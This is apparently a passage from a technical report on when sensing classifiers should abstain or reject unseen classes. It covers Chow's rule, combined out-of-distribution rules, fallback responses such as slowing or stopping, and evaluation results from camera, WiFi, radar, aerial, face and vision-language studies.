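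An operator may be unable to assign a numerical loss to an abstention, particularly if errors and abstentions have different kinds of consequences, such as a false record of a rare species and a few minutes of someone's time. The operator can instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many inputs as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that both of these approaches lead to the same kind of rule as assigning a loss to abstention: answer if the expected loss of the best label is below a threshold, and abstain if it is above.

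The system may need to choose at random which inputs exactly at the threshold to answer. Suppose the reserve allows an error rate of 5%. Answering all 800 detections that have at least a 90% probability of being correct gives 26 expected errors, which is below the limit, so the system can also answer some of the 100 detections at 70%. Answering 56 of these, chosen at random, brings the total to 42.8 expected errors in 856 answers, or 5%. Each of the 56 has a 30% chance of being wrong, so a limit on the average error rate does not limit the risk of any single answer. An operator who needs to limit that risk should set the threshold directly.

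In practice, the operator has to estimate the error rate from a sample. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses labelled examples to set the abstention threshold, given a maximum error rate and a permitted chance of exceeding it.

### A rule for ambiguous and unseen inputs together

Chow's rule handles ambiguous inputs but not unseen classes. The best possible score for only detecting inputs from unseen classes is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely an input is under the unseen classes than under the known ones. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the likelihood ratio is no longer the best score when the system must also classify known inputs correctly.

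Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for both tasks together. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a known input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an unseen one, and $1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of mislabelling a known one. Let $p_{\text{known}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{unseen}}(x)$ be the densities of known and unseen inputs at $x$, and $p_{\max}(x)$ the highest class probability, assuming the input is known. Accepting $x$ then has an expected cost proportional to

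$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,p_{\text{known}}(x)\,\bigl(1-p_{\max}(x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{unseen}}(x)$$

while rejecting it costs $c_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{known}}(x)$ on the same scale. Dividing both by $p_{\text{known}}(x)$ shows that the system should reject when

$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\bigl(1-p_{\max}(x)\bigr) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{p_{\text{unseen}}(x)}{p_{\text{known}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}$$

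Setting $c_{\text{out}}=0$ gives a version of Chow's rule, and setting $c_{\text{in}}+c_{\text{out}}=1$ leaves only the likelihood ratio. With $c_{\text{in}}=0.1$ and $c_{\text{out}}=0.3$, the rule treats three photographs as follows:

| Photograph | Highest class probability | Unseen density ÷ known density | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, ordinary fox | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.027 | Accept |
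| A blurred fox | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.195 | Reject |
| A clear animal with odd proportions | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.162 | Reject |

The odd animal has the same class probability as the ordinary fox, so Chow's rule would accept both. The combined rule rejects the odd animal even though its photograph is twice as typical of known classes as of unseen ones.

The costs in this rule already include the base rate of unseen classes. If that rate is $\pi$, a needless rejection costs $a$ and accepting an unseen input costs $u$, then

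$$\frac{c_{\text{out}}}{c_{\text{in}}} = \frac{\pi\,u}{(1-\pi)\,a}$$

In the reserve, where $\pi$ is 1%, the settings above would mean that missing one unseen animal is as bad as 297 needless rejections. At a base rate of 20%, they would mean it is as bad as 12. If a miss is in fact as bad as 12 needless rejections, the reserve should accept an unusual animal in an ordinary year but reject the same animal after an influx of new species.

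*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) similarly builds on Chow's principle, with different losses for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting an input.

### How a fixed softmax threshold can reject the wrong inputs

Narasimhan and colleagues also proved that a fixed threshold on the top softmax probability can be arbitrarily bad at detecting unseen classes. Softmax assigns all the probability to known classes, so it in effect divides each class's true probability by the probability that the input belongs to a known class. The more likely the input is to be unseen, the more this division inflates the probabilities of the known classes. Suppose one photograph certainly shows a known species, with probabilities of 50% for fox, 30% for badger and 20% for deer. Another has a 90% chance of showing an unseen species, 9% of showing a fox and 0.5% each for badger and deer. The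 top softmax probability is 50% for the first photograph and 9%/10%, or 90%, for the second. A threshold of 80% would therefore reject the first photograph and accept the second, even though the second probably shows an unseen species.

The proof that no fixed threshold is safe uses inputs for which all $K$ known classes are equally likely. The top softmax probability is then always $1/K$, however likely the input is to be unseen. A threshold at or below $1/K$ therefore accepts all of these inputs, even if nearly all are unseen, and a higher threshold rejects them all, even if nearly all are known. Narasimhan and colleagues give an example where the maximum logit also fails, with three known classes and one unseen class whose inputs tend to get higher logits than the known ones.

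This is a worst case, and the softmax score usually does better on real images. The combined rule is optimal in theory, but it depends on the density of unseen inputs, which nobody knows in practice. Narasimhan and colleagues substituted existing rejection scores for the density ratio and tested the result with ImageNet as the known data and eight collections of unknown images. They measured the weighted errors among accepted images, averaged over different rates of abstention, so lower scores were better. Their best version scored 0.145 on photographs of faces, where the softmax threshold scored 0.241, but on textures it scored 0.252 and the softmax threshold 0.220. It beat the softmax threshold on five collections and lost on three, and the researchers attributed such losses to poor estimates of the density ratio.

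Few studies jointly test whether a system abstains on known inputs it would mislabel and on unknown inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that most metrics still score these two kinds of error separately, although a deployed system encounters both.

### Giving a less specific answer

Chow's rule assigns abstention a single penalty, but the size of that penalty depends on what the system does instead of answering. Often it can still give a partial answer. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024) arranges the classes in a tree and lets the classifier give a broader category when its confidence in a specific one is too low. If a dark photograph has a 50% chance of showing a red deer, 45% a wild boar and 5% a fox, no species reaches a 90% threshold, but "large mammal", which covers deer and boar, reaches 95%.

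A coarser label gives less information, and the paper's measure of coverage accounts for this. An answer at the root of the tree counts as a rejection, and a broad category counts as a partial answer. One way to measure the information is to count the yes-or-no questions that an answer settles. Identifying one of 32 equally common species settles five questions, and narrowing them to a group of four settles three, or 60% of the total. That may be enough for someone counting large mammals near a road but useless for a census of wild boar.

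Coarser labels help with an unseen species only if the system detects that something is wrong. The classifier gives the raccoon dog a 94% probability of being a fox, which is high enough that it would not fall back to a coarser label. It divides the fallen umbrella's probability evenly among fox, badger and deer, so it would label the umbrella "mammal" with 100% probability. A separate rejection score has to catch such cases. Once they are caught, the raccoon dog can be correctly labelled "carnivore", but the tree has no correct label for the umbrella.

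A prediction set is more flexible because it can combine species from different branches, such as "fox or deer". It is useful to a ranger, who can look for the features that distinguish the two, but not to a database that accepts only one species per record. Its coverage guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, and it needs a "joker" label to allow for unseen classes.

### Waiting for more readings

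A camera trap can take several pictures of an animal before labelling it. If the system labels each picture correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, at least three out of five labels will be correct 94% of the time. Taking more pictures delays the answer, and it does not correct a systematic error, so the system may label the same raccoon dog a fox in all ten pictures it takes.

*Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* (Shinde, Shete and Mehendale, October 2026) measured both the benefit and the delay of abstaining in a prosthetic arm. Three sensors on the forearm recorded the muscles' electrical activity. A classifier recognised three gestures (opening the hand, closing it and bending the wrist) from 0.6-second stretches of signal, called windows. The system discarded any prediction whose top class probability was below 0.65 and collected the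 rest in a buffer of five. It then sent the arm the most common gesture in the buffer. The arm held its previous position until the buffer was full and whenever the system discarded a prediction.

Shinde and colleagues recorded 13 adults with intact limbs and compared four versions of the system on the same windows:

| Version | Wrong commands, as a share of those issued | Windows rejected | Median delay |
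|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 19.8% | 0% | 0.60 s |
| With the confidence threshold | 8.6% | 15.1% | 1.14 s |
| With voting | 9.4% | 2.7% | 1.68 s |
| With both | 5.0% | 18.4% | 1.95 s |

Voting alone raised the share of correct commands from 80.2% to 90.6%, less than the 94% expected if errors were independent. Neighbouring windows overlap and come from the same movement, so their predictions probably tend to be wrong together. The threshold and the vote also caught some of the same mistakes. If they had worked independently, the full system would have issued 4.1% wrong commands instead of 5.0%. A buffer of nine predictions reduced wrong commands to 3.5% but increased the delay to just over three seconds.

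The threshold alone rejected 81.5% of movements that the classifier had not learned and 80.9% of windows with the arm at rest, but it also rejected 17.6% of genuine gestures. Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold cannot stop confident mistakes, which made up 7.4% of windows. They did not report separately how the full system handled unlearned movements. Voting might help little when the user holds such a movement for several seconds, since the same wrong gesture could fill the buffer.

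In bench tests, a 3D-printed arm completed 12 of 15 trials. In one failure, the system rejected the start of a real attempt to close the hand. The other two followed muscle fatigue, which weakened the signal. With so few trials, the arm's true success rate could be much higher or lower than 80%. Nobody with an amputation took part, and nobody wore the arm. The average delay between gesture and visible movement was 2.3 seconds, which Shinde and colleagues consider at or beyond the usual limit for a responsive prosthesis.

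### Consulting another sensor

A different sensor can supply evidence that more readings from the same one cannot. If a photograph is too dark to identify an animal, the reserve could switch on an infrared lamp or check a nearby microphone for its call. This uses battery power and may disturb the animal, so it is worth doing only if it resolves enough uncertain identifications.

Suppose an abstention carries a loss of 0.2, and the second sensor identifies the animal with certainty in 60% of doubtful cases and adds nothing in the rest. If using the sensor adds a loss of 0.05, the average loss for a doubtful case falls from 0.2 to 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.13. The sensor stops being worthwhile if using it adds a loss of more than 0.12.

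This calculation assumes that the second sensor's classifier has a class for the species. A sound classifier with no class for raccoon dogs may match the call to a fox and appear to confirm the camera's mistake. If both classifiers were trained on the same list of species, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Keeping a record or asking a person

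When an immediate answer is unnecessary, the system can save the input as an "unclassified event", along with the time, place, scores and sensor state. This preserves evidence that a wrong label would hide, and staff can later look for groups of similar recordings that may belong to a new species. But most of these events will come from known classes, since only 50 of the reserve's 545 rejections a day come from unseen ones.

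Statistics that leave out unclassified events can be biased. Suppose 1,000 foxes and 1,000 badgers pass the cameras, and the system rejects 5% of the foxes but 20% of the badgers. The records will show 950 foxes and 800 badgers, even though equal numbers passed. Narasimhan and colleagues raise a related concern, citing earlier evidence that Chow's rule can widen differences in accuracy between groups. Labelling a random sample of the unclassified events would let the reserve estimate and correct the bias.

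Referral sends the input to a person, who may recognise a species that the classifier has never learned. The expected loss from referral includes the person's mistakes as well as their time. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a review adds 0.05, and the reviewer is wrong in 10% of the referred cases, then a referral has an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, so the system should answer by itself whenever it is at least 85% sure. The loss also rises as cases pile up, since a late answer may be useless.

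### Slowing down or stopping

Machines that move cannot always wait for human review. *An open-set hybrid CNN-TCN network for human action recognition* (Abdullah, Rajathi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for robots that share a workspace with people. It classifies a worker's actions from short windows of camera video. If it does not recognise an action, it signals the robot to slow down or make a protective stop.

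The system first calculates the energy $E$ of the class scores and converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which is higher for less familiar actions. It then averages this number with the doubt about the top class, whose probability is $p$:

$$n = \frac{1}{1+e^{-E}}, \qquad r = 0.5\,n + 0.5\,(1-p)$$

An energy of −2.5 gives $n = 0.076$, and with a top probability of 95%, the risk score $r$ is 0.06. An energy of −0.8 gives $n = 0.310$, and with a top probability of 60%, $r$ is 0.36. The robot slows or stops only after the risk has been high, or the action unknown, for several windows in a row. It resumes normal operation only after the risk has stayed below a lower limit for the same number of windows. The two limits keep the robot from repeatedly stopping and starting when the risk hovers near one of them.

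Abdullah and colleagues tested the recognition system on NTU RGB+D 120, a dataset of recorded human actions, and withheld some actions from training. The system named 93.2% of known actions correctly when the people were new to it and 91.0% when the camera angle was new. It wrongly rejected 8.2% of windows showing known actions when the threshold was set to catch 95% of unknown actions. It processed each window in 15 milliseconds on a small computer suitable for a robot.

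The delay before a robot reacts would be much longer than 15 milliseconds. At 30 frames a second, each 32-frame window spans about a second, and a new window is ready every 0.27 seconds. Requiring three risky windows in a row would add roughly half a second. With one decision per window, the system would make 13,500 decisions an hour and wrongly reject about 1,100 of them. If these errors were independent, three in a row would occur only about seven times an hour, but neighbouring windows share 24 of their 32 frames, so the real number would probably be higher.

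These tests did not include a robot, so they show how often the system would request a stop but not whether stopping would prevent injuries. Abdullah and colleagues leave comparing fallbacks, including their effect on working time, to future research.

### When stopping is dangerous

Abdullah and colleagues argue that an unclear input should count as unknown because a wrong label is worse, but this is true only if the system's response to "unknown" is safe. A robot that freezes while a worker's hand is caught between its arm and a fixture may prolong the injury. Holding its previous position is a good fallback for a prosthetic hand carrying a glass, but not when the user is trying to let go of a hot pan. A driverless car that stops when unsure may cause a collision or block an ambulance. In December 2025, driverless cars that stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco held up traffic.

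Chow's rule can take this into account if the cost of abstaining varies with the situation. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives this form of the rule, with a cost $c(x)$ for each input $x$ and a threshold of $1-c(x)$. A machine that can respond in several ways can apply the same reasoning by comparing the expected cost of each response. Suppose a car sees something in its lane that has a 5% chance of being a real obstacle. Carrying on costs 100 if the obstacle is real and nothing otherwise. Slowing down costs 0.5 on a quiet street and 2 on a motorway, plus 40 if the obstacle is real. Stopping costs 1 on the street and 20 on the motorway, where another vehicle may hit the car from behind.

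| Response | Expected cost on a quiet street | Expected cost on a motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 5 | 5 |
| Slow down | 2.5 | 4 |
| Stop | 1 | 20 |

For the same camera image and the same classifier uncertainty, stopping is the best response on the street and by far the worst on the motorway. No single fallback is therefore safe everywhere, and a rejection score alone is not enough to choose one. Singapore advises that a system should shut down safely when a person cannot take control, but this works only if a safe way to shut down exists. For a car on a motorway, shutting down safely may mean driving on to the next exit even though the system still cannot identify what is in the image.

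## How is rejection of unseen classes tested, and how well does it work on real sensors?

Nobody can collect examples of every class a sensor will meet, so researchers hold out one or more of the classes they have to stand in for unseen ones. They train the classifier on the rest and test it on new inputs from both groups. Many studies repeat this with different held-out classes, because some are much easier to detect than others.

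Some test set-ups can make a system look better than it is. If the unknown classes come from a different dataset, the system may reject them because of the camera or microphone rather than the class. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSAJEV*, a study of aerial photographs, call this a recurring pitfall in their field and recommend hiding classes within a single dataset. If the same people or sites appear in training and testing, known classes are easier to accept than they would be with new people or sites. A pretrained model may also have seen the "hidden" classes during pretraining.

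### The usual measures and what they hide

Suppose a test contains nine photographs. Five show known species and have rejection scores of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. The other four show hidden species and have scores of 4, 7, 8 and 9. The classifier names four of the five known animals correctly.

In 18 of the 20 pairs of an unseen and a known photograph, the unseen one has the higher rejection score, so the AUROC is 0.90. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, and does not measure whether the classifier labels known inputs correctly.

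The false positive rate at 95% true positives describes performance at a single threshold. It is the share of unseen inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of known inputs, which count as the positives. With only five known photographs, the system has to accept all five to reach 95%, and it then also accepts one of the four unseen photographs, or 25%. A system can have a good AUROC and still do poorly on this measure. In one test by Chen and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.91, but the system accepted 47% of unseen images.

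Some studies count unseen inputs, rather than known ones, as the positives. In *An Empirical Study of Open-Set Gesture Recognition on WiFi BVP Features*, Zhao and Wang (2026) define the "false positive rate" as the share of known inputs wrongly rejected when the system catches 80% of unseen ones. This rate is not comparable with false positive rates from studies that count known inputs as the positives.

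The open-set classification curve also accounts for whether the system names known inputs correctly. For each threshold, it plots the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and names correctly against the share of unseen inputs it accepts. At the threshold above, these shares are 80% and 25%. Researchers often report the area under the curve, but a low area can result from poor rejection or poor naming. In the test with an AUROC of 0.91, the area was only 0.27 because the classifier named 27% of the seen images correctly.

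Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy, which is the share of inputs a system handles correctly at a threshold chosen beforehand using stand-in unknowns. If the stand-ins led to a threshold of 6, the system would correctly name four known animals and reject three unseen ones, so its accuracy would be 7/9, or 78%. When unseen classes are as rare as they are in the reserve, they barely affect this number, so a system can score well even if it rejects none of them.

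### What the error rates mean for a day's work

Suppose the reserve's system rejects 80% of unseen inputs at a false rejection rate of 5%. Of the 10,000 daily detections, 100 come from unseen classes and 9,900 from known ones. The system correctly rejects 80 detections and wrongly rejects 495, so 14% of its 575 daily rejections come from unseen classes.

This result comes from the low base rate, not a poor detector. If the scores of known and unseen inputs follow normal distributions of equal width, a detector that catches 80% of unseen inputs while falsely rejecting 5% of known ones has an AUROC of 0.96. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would catch about 32 unseen animals a day for the same 495 false alarms.

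Reducing false rejections helps more than catching more unseen inputs. If the system caught all 100 unseen animals, they would still make up only 17% of rejected detections. Halving the false rejection rate would raise their share to 24%, and lowering that rate to 0.8% would raise it to about half. Even without these improvements, unseen animals are 14 times as common among rejected detections as among all the day's detections, and only 20 remain among the 9,425 accepted detections.

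### WiFi gestures

A moving body alters the radio waves between a WiFi transmitter and receiver, and software can use these changes to estimate how fast parts of the body are moving in each direction. In an October 2026 study, Zhao and Wang used about 1,870 recordings of each of six gestures, made by 15 people in three rooms. They hid each gesture in turn and trained a network on the other five. The training and test recordings included the same people but shared no combination of person, position and orientation.

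Without rejection, the network classified 77% to 84% of known gestures correctly, but it also gave 50% to 74% of hidden gestures a known label with more than 80% confidence. Zhao and Wang compared seven rejection methods on three of the gestures and found AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.84. The table shows four of the methods, in a single run without further training of the network. The last method in the table is a small extra network trained to reject artificial mixtures of known gestures.

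| Hidden gesture | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | Distance to nearest prototype | Network trained on mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push and pull | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Drawing an O | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Drawing a zigzag | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

A different method leads in each row, but some leads are fragile. The mixture network's advantage over energy on "push and pull" shrank from 0.04 to 0.01 over three runs.

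Zhao and Wang set each threshold on training recordings so that the system accepted 95% of known gestures, and kept it fixed during testing. Using the energy score, the system rejected 40.5% of the hidden zigzags at this threshold and 76.0% at one meant to accept 80% of known gestures. They report a "known-class accuracy" of 92.0% at the first threshold. This appears to be the share of known gestures accepted, which fits their other figures; it cannot be the share named correctly, because that was only 83% before any rejection. If so, the system wrongly rejected 8% of known gestures rather than the intended 5%, probably because the network had already trained on the recordings used to set the threshold.

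They also looked for what makes a gesture hard to reject. The share of a hidden gesture's recordings that the network confidently mislabelled predicted the average AUROC very well ($R^2$ = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit). The distance between the hidden gesture's average features and those of the nearest known gesture explained almost none of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.02). The first result is partly built in, because a confident mislabelling is a failure of the softmax score, which is one of the seven methods in the average, and several others use the same class scores. The evidence is also weak because there were only six gestures. In practice, an operator cannot measure confident mislabelling of a gesture that nobody has yet recorded.

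### Motion sensors in glasses

Cortese, Solbiati and colleagues (February 2026), in *Open-Set Recognition of Human Activities from Head-Mounted Inertial Sensor*, ran a stricter test by holding out people as well as activities. Their sensors, an accelerometer and a gyroscope in a glasses frame, recorded movement in three-second windows. Their own dataset covered nine activities, with 25 people doing the seated ones and only five doing the rest. They also used six activities by 20 people from a public dataset. In each round, they left one activity and one person out of training.

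The comparison covered six scores, all computed from the network's class scores. One, kernel density estimation, measures how densely the class scores of training examples are clustered around those of the new input. The table gives AUROCs for two of the easiest and two of the hardest activities.

| Hidden activity | Maximum logit | Energy | Kernel density | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking the head (own data) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
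| Sitting still (own data) | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Lying down (public data) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Running (public data) | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

An AUROC of 0.37 means that running usually got a more familiar energy score than the activities the network had learned. Running produces large accelerations, as do walking and climbing stairs, so the network classified it as one of them with high confidence. The highest AUROC for running, 0.72, came from a method not shown in the table. It compares a sample's distance to the nearest example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class.

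Cortese and colleagues attribute the poor results for sitting still to the lack of any other calm activity in training, which left the network with no example of little movement. When they hid "still" in the public data, "lying down" remained in training, and the AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90. This is a useful hint for choosing training classes, but it comes from one comparison between two datasets that also differ in other ways.

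How well the network classified an activity did not reliably indicate how well that activity was detected when left out of training. "Speaking" had the lowest F1 score, 0.47, yet kernel density estimation detected it as unseen with an AUROC of 0.91. Cortese and colleagues set no rejection threshold, so we cannot tell from their results how many unseen activities a pair of glasses would detect in use.

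### Radar that recognises people

In *A Joint Gesture-Identity Recognition Framework Based on 4D Millimeter-Wave Radar Sensing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (November 2025) used radar to identify people from the way they gesture, so each class is a person. Seven volunteers performed seven gestures 40 times each. The open-set test treated six volunteers as known and the seventh as unknown. The system classified a person as unknown if the highest softmax probability was below a threshold.

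| Threshold | Accuracy on the six known people | Unknown person's gestures rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 96.4% | 86.1% |
| 0.7 | 95.9% | 91.1% |
| 0.8 | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 lowered accuracy by nearly four percentage points and rejected only two more of the unknown person's 280 gestures. Choosing 0.7 for that reason would mean using the test results to set the threshold, and Wu and colleagues do not report one they had fixed in advance.

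The simplest rejection score did well here, but the result is weak evidence about strangers in general because the test included only one unknown person, who may move in an unusually distinctive way. The other six people's gestures were split at random, with 80% used for training and the rest for testing, so both sets contained recordings from the same days. The system would probably reject enrolled people more often if their movements had changed since enrolment.

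### Aerial photographs

Chen and colleagues tested scene recognition on two datasets in October 2026. They split one into 14 seen and 7 unseen scene types, and the other into 20 seen and 10 unseen. The seen and unseen scenes in each split came from the same dataset, and the researchers did not hold out regions or sensors separately.

The classifier is a small multimodal language model. It receives a photograph and a lettered list of class names, and outputs a letter. Its ordinary confidence score is the softmax probability of the most likely letter. The alternative method, RSAJEV, uses the model's internal features instead. It builds a prototype for each class from 16 reference photographs and measures how far a new photograph's features are from the nearest prototype, using either the angle between them or Mahalanobis distance.

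| Dataset | Training of the model | AUROC, letter confidence | AUROC, Mahalanobis distance | Unseen images accepted at 95% acceptance of seen ones, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 scene types | On the other dataset | 0.39 | 0.91 | 47% |
| 21 scene types | On the 14 seen types only | 0.76 | 0.94 | 29% |
| 30 scene types | On the other dataset | 0.73 | 0.99 | 6% |
| 30 scene types | On the 20 seen types only | 0.96 | 0.99 | 2% |

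In the first row, the model was more confident about unseen scenes than about seen ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model's earlier training on a different list of classes, and the effect disappeared when they retrained it on only the 14 seen types. The second and fourth rows are therefore the fairer tests of rejection. The features did better than the letters in both, by a wide margin on the smaller dataset.

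These are the best results so far for unseen classes, as opposed to unseen people. However, airports, beaches and car parks are easier to tell apart by sight than two pipistrelle species are by sound. The large collections of images and text originally used to train the model also probably included many of the "unseen" scenes.

### Faces

In face recognition, rejecting unseen classes means deciding whether a person is enrolled at all. In *Controlled Evaluation of Hybrid Multi-Face Recognition Pipelines for Real-Time Occluded Face Recognition*, Abdullahu, Kadriu and Piangerelli (June 2026) tested systems that had learned 15 people from photographs of uncovered faces. They used photographs of the same people with masks or with patches over an eye or the nose, and 1,100 images of people who were not enrolled. They chose a confidence threshold of 0.60 on separate photographs of uncovered faces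 and kept it for all the tests.

A rejection rate means little unless the study also reports results for known classes. The best system rejected 1,052 of the 1,100 unknown images (95.6%) and named 99.2% of the covered faces correctly. Two older methods rejected every unknown image, but one of them also rejected all the enrolled people. Even before the threshold was applied, it had named only 18% of them correctly.

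That test was small and narrow, since the 15 people were all family members or friends of the researchers. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, from July 2026, used photographs of 2,123 people to search a set of up to 12,926 enrolled people. In half of the searches, its researchers removed the person's own pictures from the enrolled set, so that the person became unknown. They then blurred the photographs or lowered their resolution to imitate poor cameras.

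A face-recognition threshold set on good photographs was almost perfect on photographs of that quality, but on the most degraded ones it accepted only 0.6% to 1.7% of enrolled people. Match scores had dropped for everybody, so the system treated nearly all known faces as unknown. Even when the threshold was re-tuned for each condition, which no operator could do without knowing the correct answers, the error rate on the most degraded photographs was about 30% to 40%.

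The proposed remedy replaces the threshold on match scores with agreement among ten separately trained face-matching networks. Each network picks the most similar enrolled person, and the system accepts the result only if all ten agree. On the most degraded photographs, this accepted 28% to 46% of enrolled people and rejected 97% to 98% of unenrolled people. Its overall accuracy nearly equalled that of the re-tuned threshold. On good photographs it was slightly worse, rejecting 92% to 94% of unenrolled people, while the re-tuned threshold rejected over 99%.

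When the ten networks agreed on an enrolled person in a degraded photograph, they were right at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the re-tuned threshold. This comparison somewhat favours the networks, because they accepted far fewer people, and a stricter threshold would also have kept mainly the clearest matches. The study covered only one demographic group and used artificial blur and low resolution. Its ten networks differed only in their random starting values, so a more varied group might agree less often, both when right and when wrong.

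### Comparing the sensors

The studies use different measures, but most of their results can be put on one scale by converting them to the reserve's 10,000 detections a day. This assumes the same error rates would apply there, which is unrealistic for animals and sounds. "Up to" marks results from studies that give only accuracy on known inputs, which also counts wrong names as errors.

| Test | Unseen inputs caught | Known inputs rejected | Rejections a day | Truly unseen |
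|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi, hidden zigzag, energy | 40.5% | 8.0% | 833 | 5% |
| Radar identity, threshold 0.7 | 91.1% | up to 4.1% | up to 496 | at least 18% |
| Aerial photographs, 14 seen types | 71.0% | 5% | 566 | 13% |
| Aerial photographs, 20 seen types | 97.5% | 5% | 593 | 16% |
| Covered faces, 15 people | 95.6% | up to 0.8% | up to 175 | at least 55% |
| Good face photographs, ten networks | 94.3% | 0.1% | 104 | 90% |
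| Badly degraded face photographs, ten networks | 98.1% | 72.3% | 7,256 | 1% |

The last two rows come from the same system and the same 12,926 enrolled people. The system catches slightly more unknowns in the degraded photographs, but the number of rejections is nearly 70 times as large. A familiar class under poor conditions can therefore cause far more trouble than unseen classes.

No rejection score performs best on every sensor. The energy score beat maximum softmax probability on all three WiFi gestures, but it had the lowest average AUROC of the six scores on both sets of motion data. Maximum softmax probability was good enough for the radar test but poor for some of the aerial photographs. Scores based on distance or density have the best record overall, ranking first on the aerial photographs and at or near the top on the motion data, although distance to a prototype led for only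 one WiFi gesture.

Public rankings are no more reliable for choosing a method. Cruz and colleagues compared PostMax with NNGuide because NNGuide led a well-known ImageNet ranking. On their network, NNGuide had an AUROC of 0.69 on one set of unknowns, NINCO, while maximum softmax probability reached 0.83.

The choice of hidden class often affects results more than the choice of scoring method. In the public motion data, AUROC averaged over the six scores ranged from 0.60 when running was hidden to 0.93 when lying down was hidden. Averaged over the six activities, the AUROC of each score ranged only from 0.70 to 0.82. An operator can choose the score but not the next unseen class, so the result for the worst hidden class is a better guide to the risk than the average.

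Unknowns that resemble known classes are also harder to reject in large image collections. PostMax had an AUROC of 0.77 on the hard unknowns, which resemble ImageNet classes, and 0.96 on photographs from iNaturalist, most of which are unlike the known classes. When it accepted 95% of known images, it accepted 68% of the look-alikes and 16% of the iNaturalist unknowns. Cruz and colleagues regard rejecting the look-alikes as closer to fine-grained categorisation than to typical open-set recognition, but the next unseen species in a wildlife reserve may well look like a known one.

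Of the six sensor studies, only the WiFi study and the two face studies report results at a threshold fixed in advance. Chen and colleagues describe setting a threshold on held-out images of seen scenes, but their open-set results use measures that do not depend on it. The WiFi threshold rejected more known gestures than intended. One face threshold, set on uncovered faces, still worked on faces with masks and patches, while the other failed when the photographs became blurred. AUROC would not have shown any of this, because it stays the same when all the scores shift by the same amount.

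### Do large pretrained models remove the problem?

A vision-language model trained on huge collections of captioned pictures can compare a photograph with any phrase, so a user can add "raccoon dog" to the list of classes without retraining the model. But someone still has to think of the phrase, and the model must have learned to associate it with the right kind of picture.

In October 2026, Luo, Yang and colleagues tested the second condition with OODConceptBench, described in *What Remains OOD?*. The benchmark has 560 short phrases in seven categories, including fictional or culturally specific things, fine-grained textures and unusual viewpoints. The full set contains 30,752 images, found by web search or made by image generators, and a harder subset contains 14,285 of them.

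The test measures the similarity between each image and its assigned phrase. A model recognises the concept if this similarity exceeds a threshold. Luo and colleagues set the threshold separately for each of 37 models, using 2,000 unrelated images of digits, pets and common objects, so that only about 5% of such images would match any phrase in the list.

The best model recognised 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the harder subset. Average recognition across all models on the harder subset ranged from 24.6% for fine-grained textures to 68.9% for synthetic and fictional things. The low result for fine-grained textures is consistent with how poorly rejection scores work on look-alikes.

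Luo and colleagues also conclude that later models are not necessarily better. Average recognition on the harder subset was 23% for models from 2021, 48% for 2022, 41% for 2023, 51% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. This is weak evidence about progress, because the averages depend on which models are in each group. The 2023 average would be 46% without two models trained on a small scale, which recognised 0.5% and 10.6%. The best model overall is also from 2023, and the 2025 group is four versions of one model, SigLIP2. The comparison includes no models from 2026 and none of the large general-purpose models that answer in words.

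The harder subset may also exaggerate the failures. Luo and colleagues built it by selecting images that an older model scored as dissimilar to their assigned phrases. They did not check by hand whether each web image matched its phrase, so this selection would tend to pick up mislabelled images as well as difficult ones. A model that does not match a mislabelled image to its assigned phrase would be counted as failing.

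The main test measures recognition rather than rejection, because a model that fails to match a photograph to "raccoon dog" might reject it or match it more strongly to "fox". A supplementary test measures rejection, using cat and dog breeds as the known classes and the benchmark's images as unknowns. The AUROC was 0.83, and when set to accept 95% of the pets, the system also accepted 65% of the unknown images. That is poor, given that most of the unknown images were chosen to be unlike everyday categories.

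Pretraining seems to help most when the operator has a few examples. Luo and colleagues trained simple classifiers on one model's features to tell benchmark images from ordinary ones. On the harder subset, the classifiers were right about 60% of the time with one example of each kind and 87% of the time with 30 examples. On the aerial photographs, 16 reference pictures per class also made the language model's features far more useful for rejection than its own stated confidence. In the reserve, a pretrained model could therefore shorten the time between the first confirmed raccoon dog and a classifier that recognises the species, but it would not ensure that anyone noticed the first animal.

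## How is human review arranged around an automatic sensing system?

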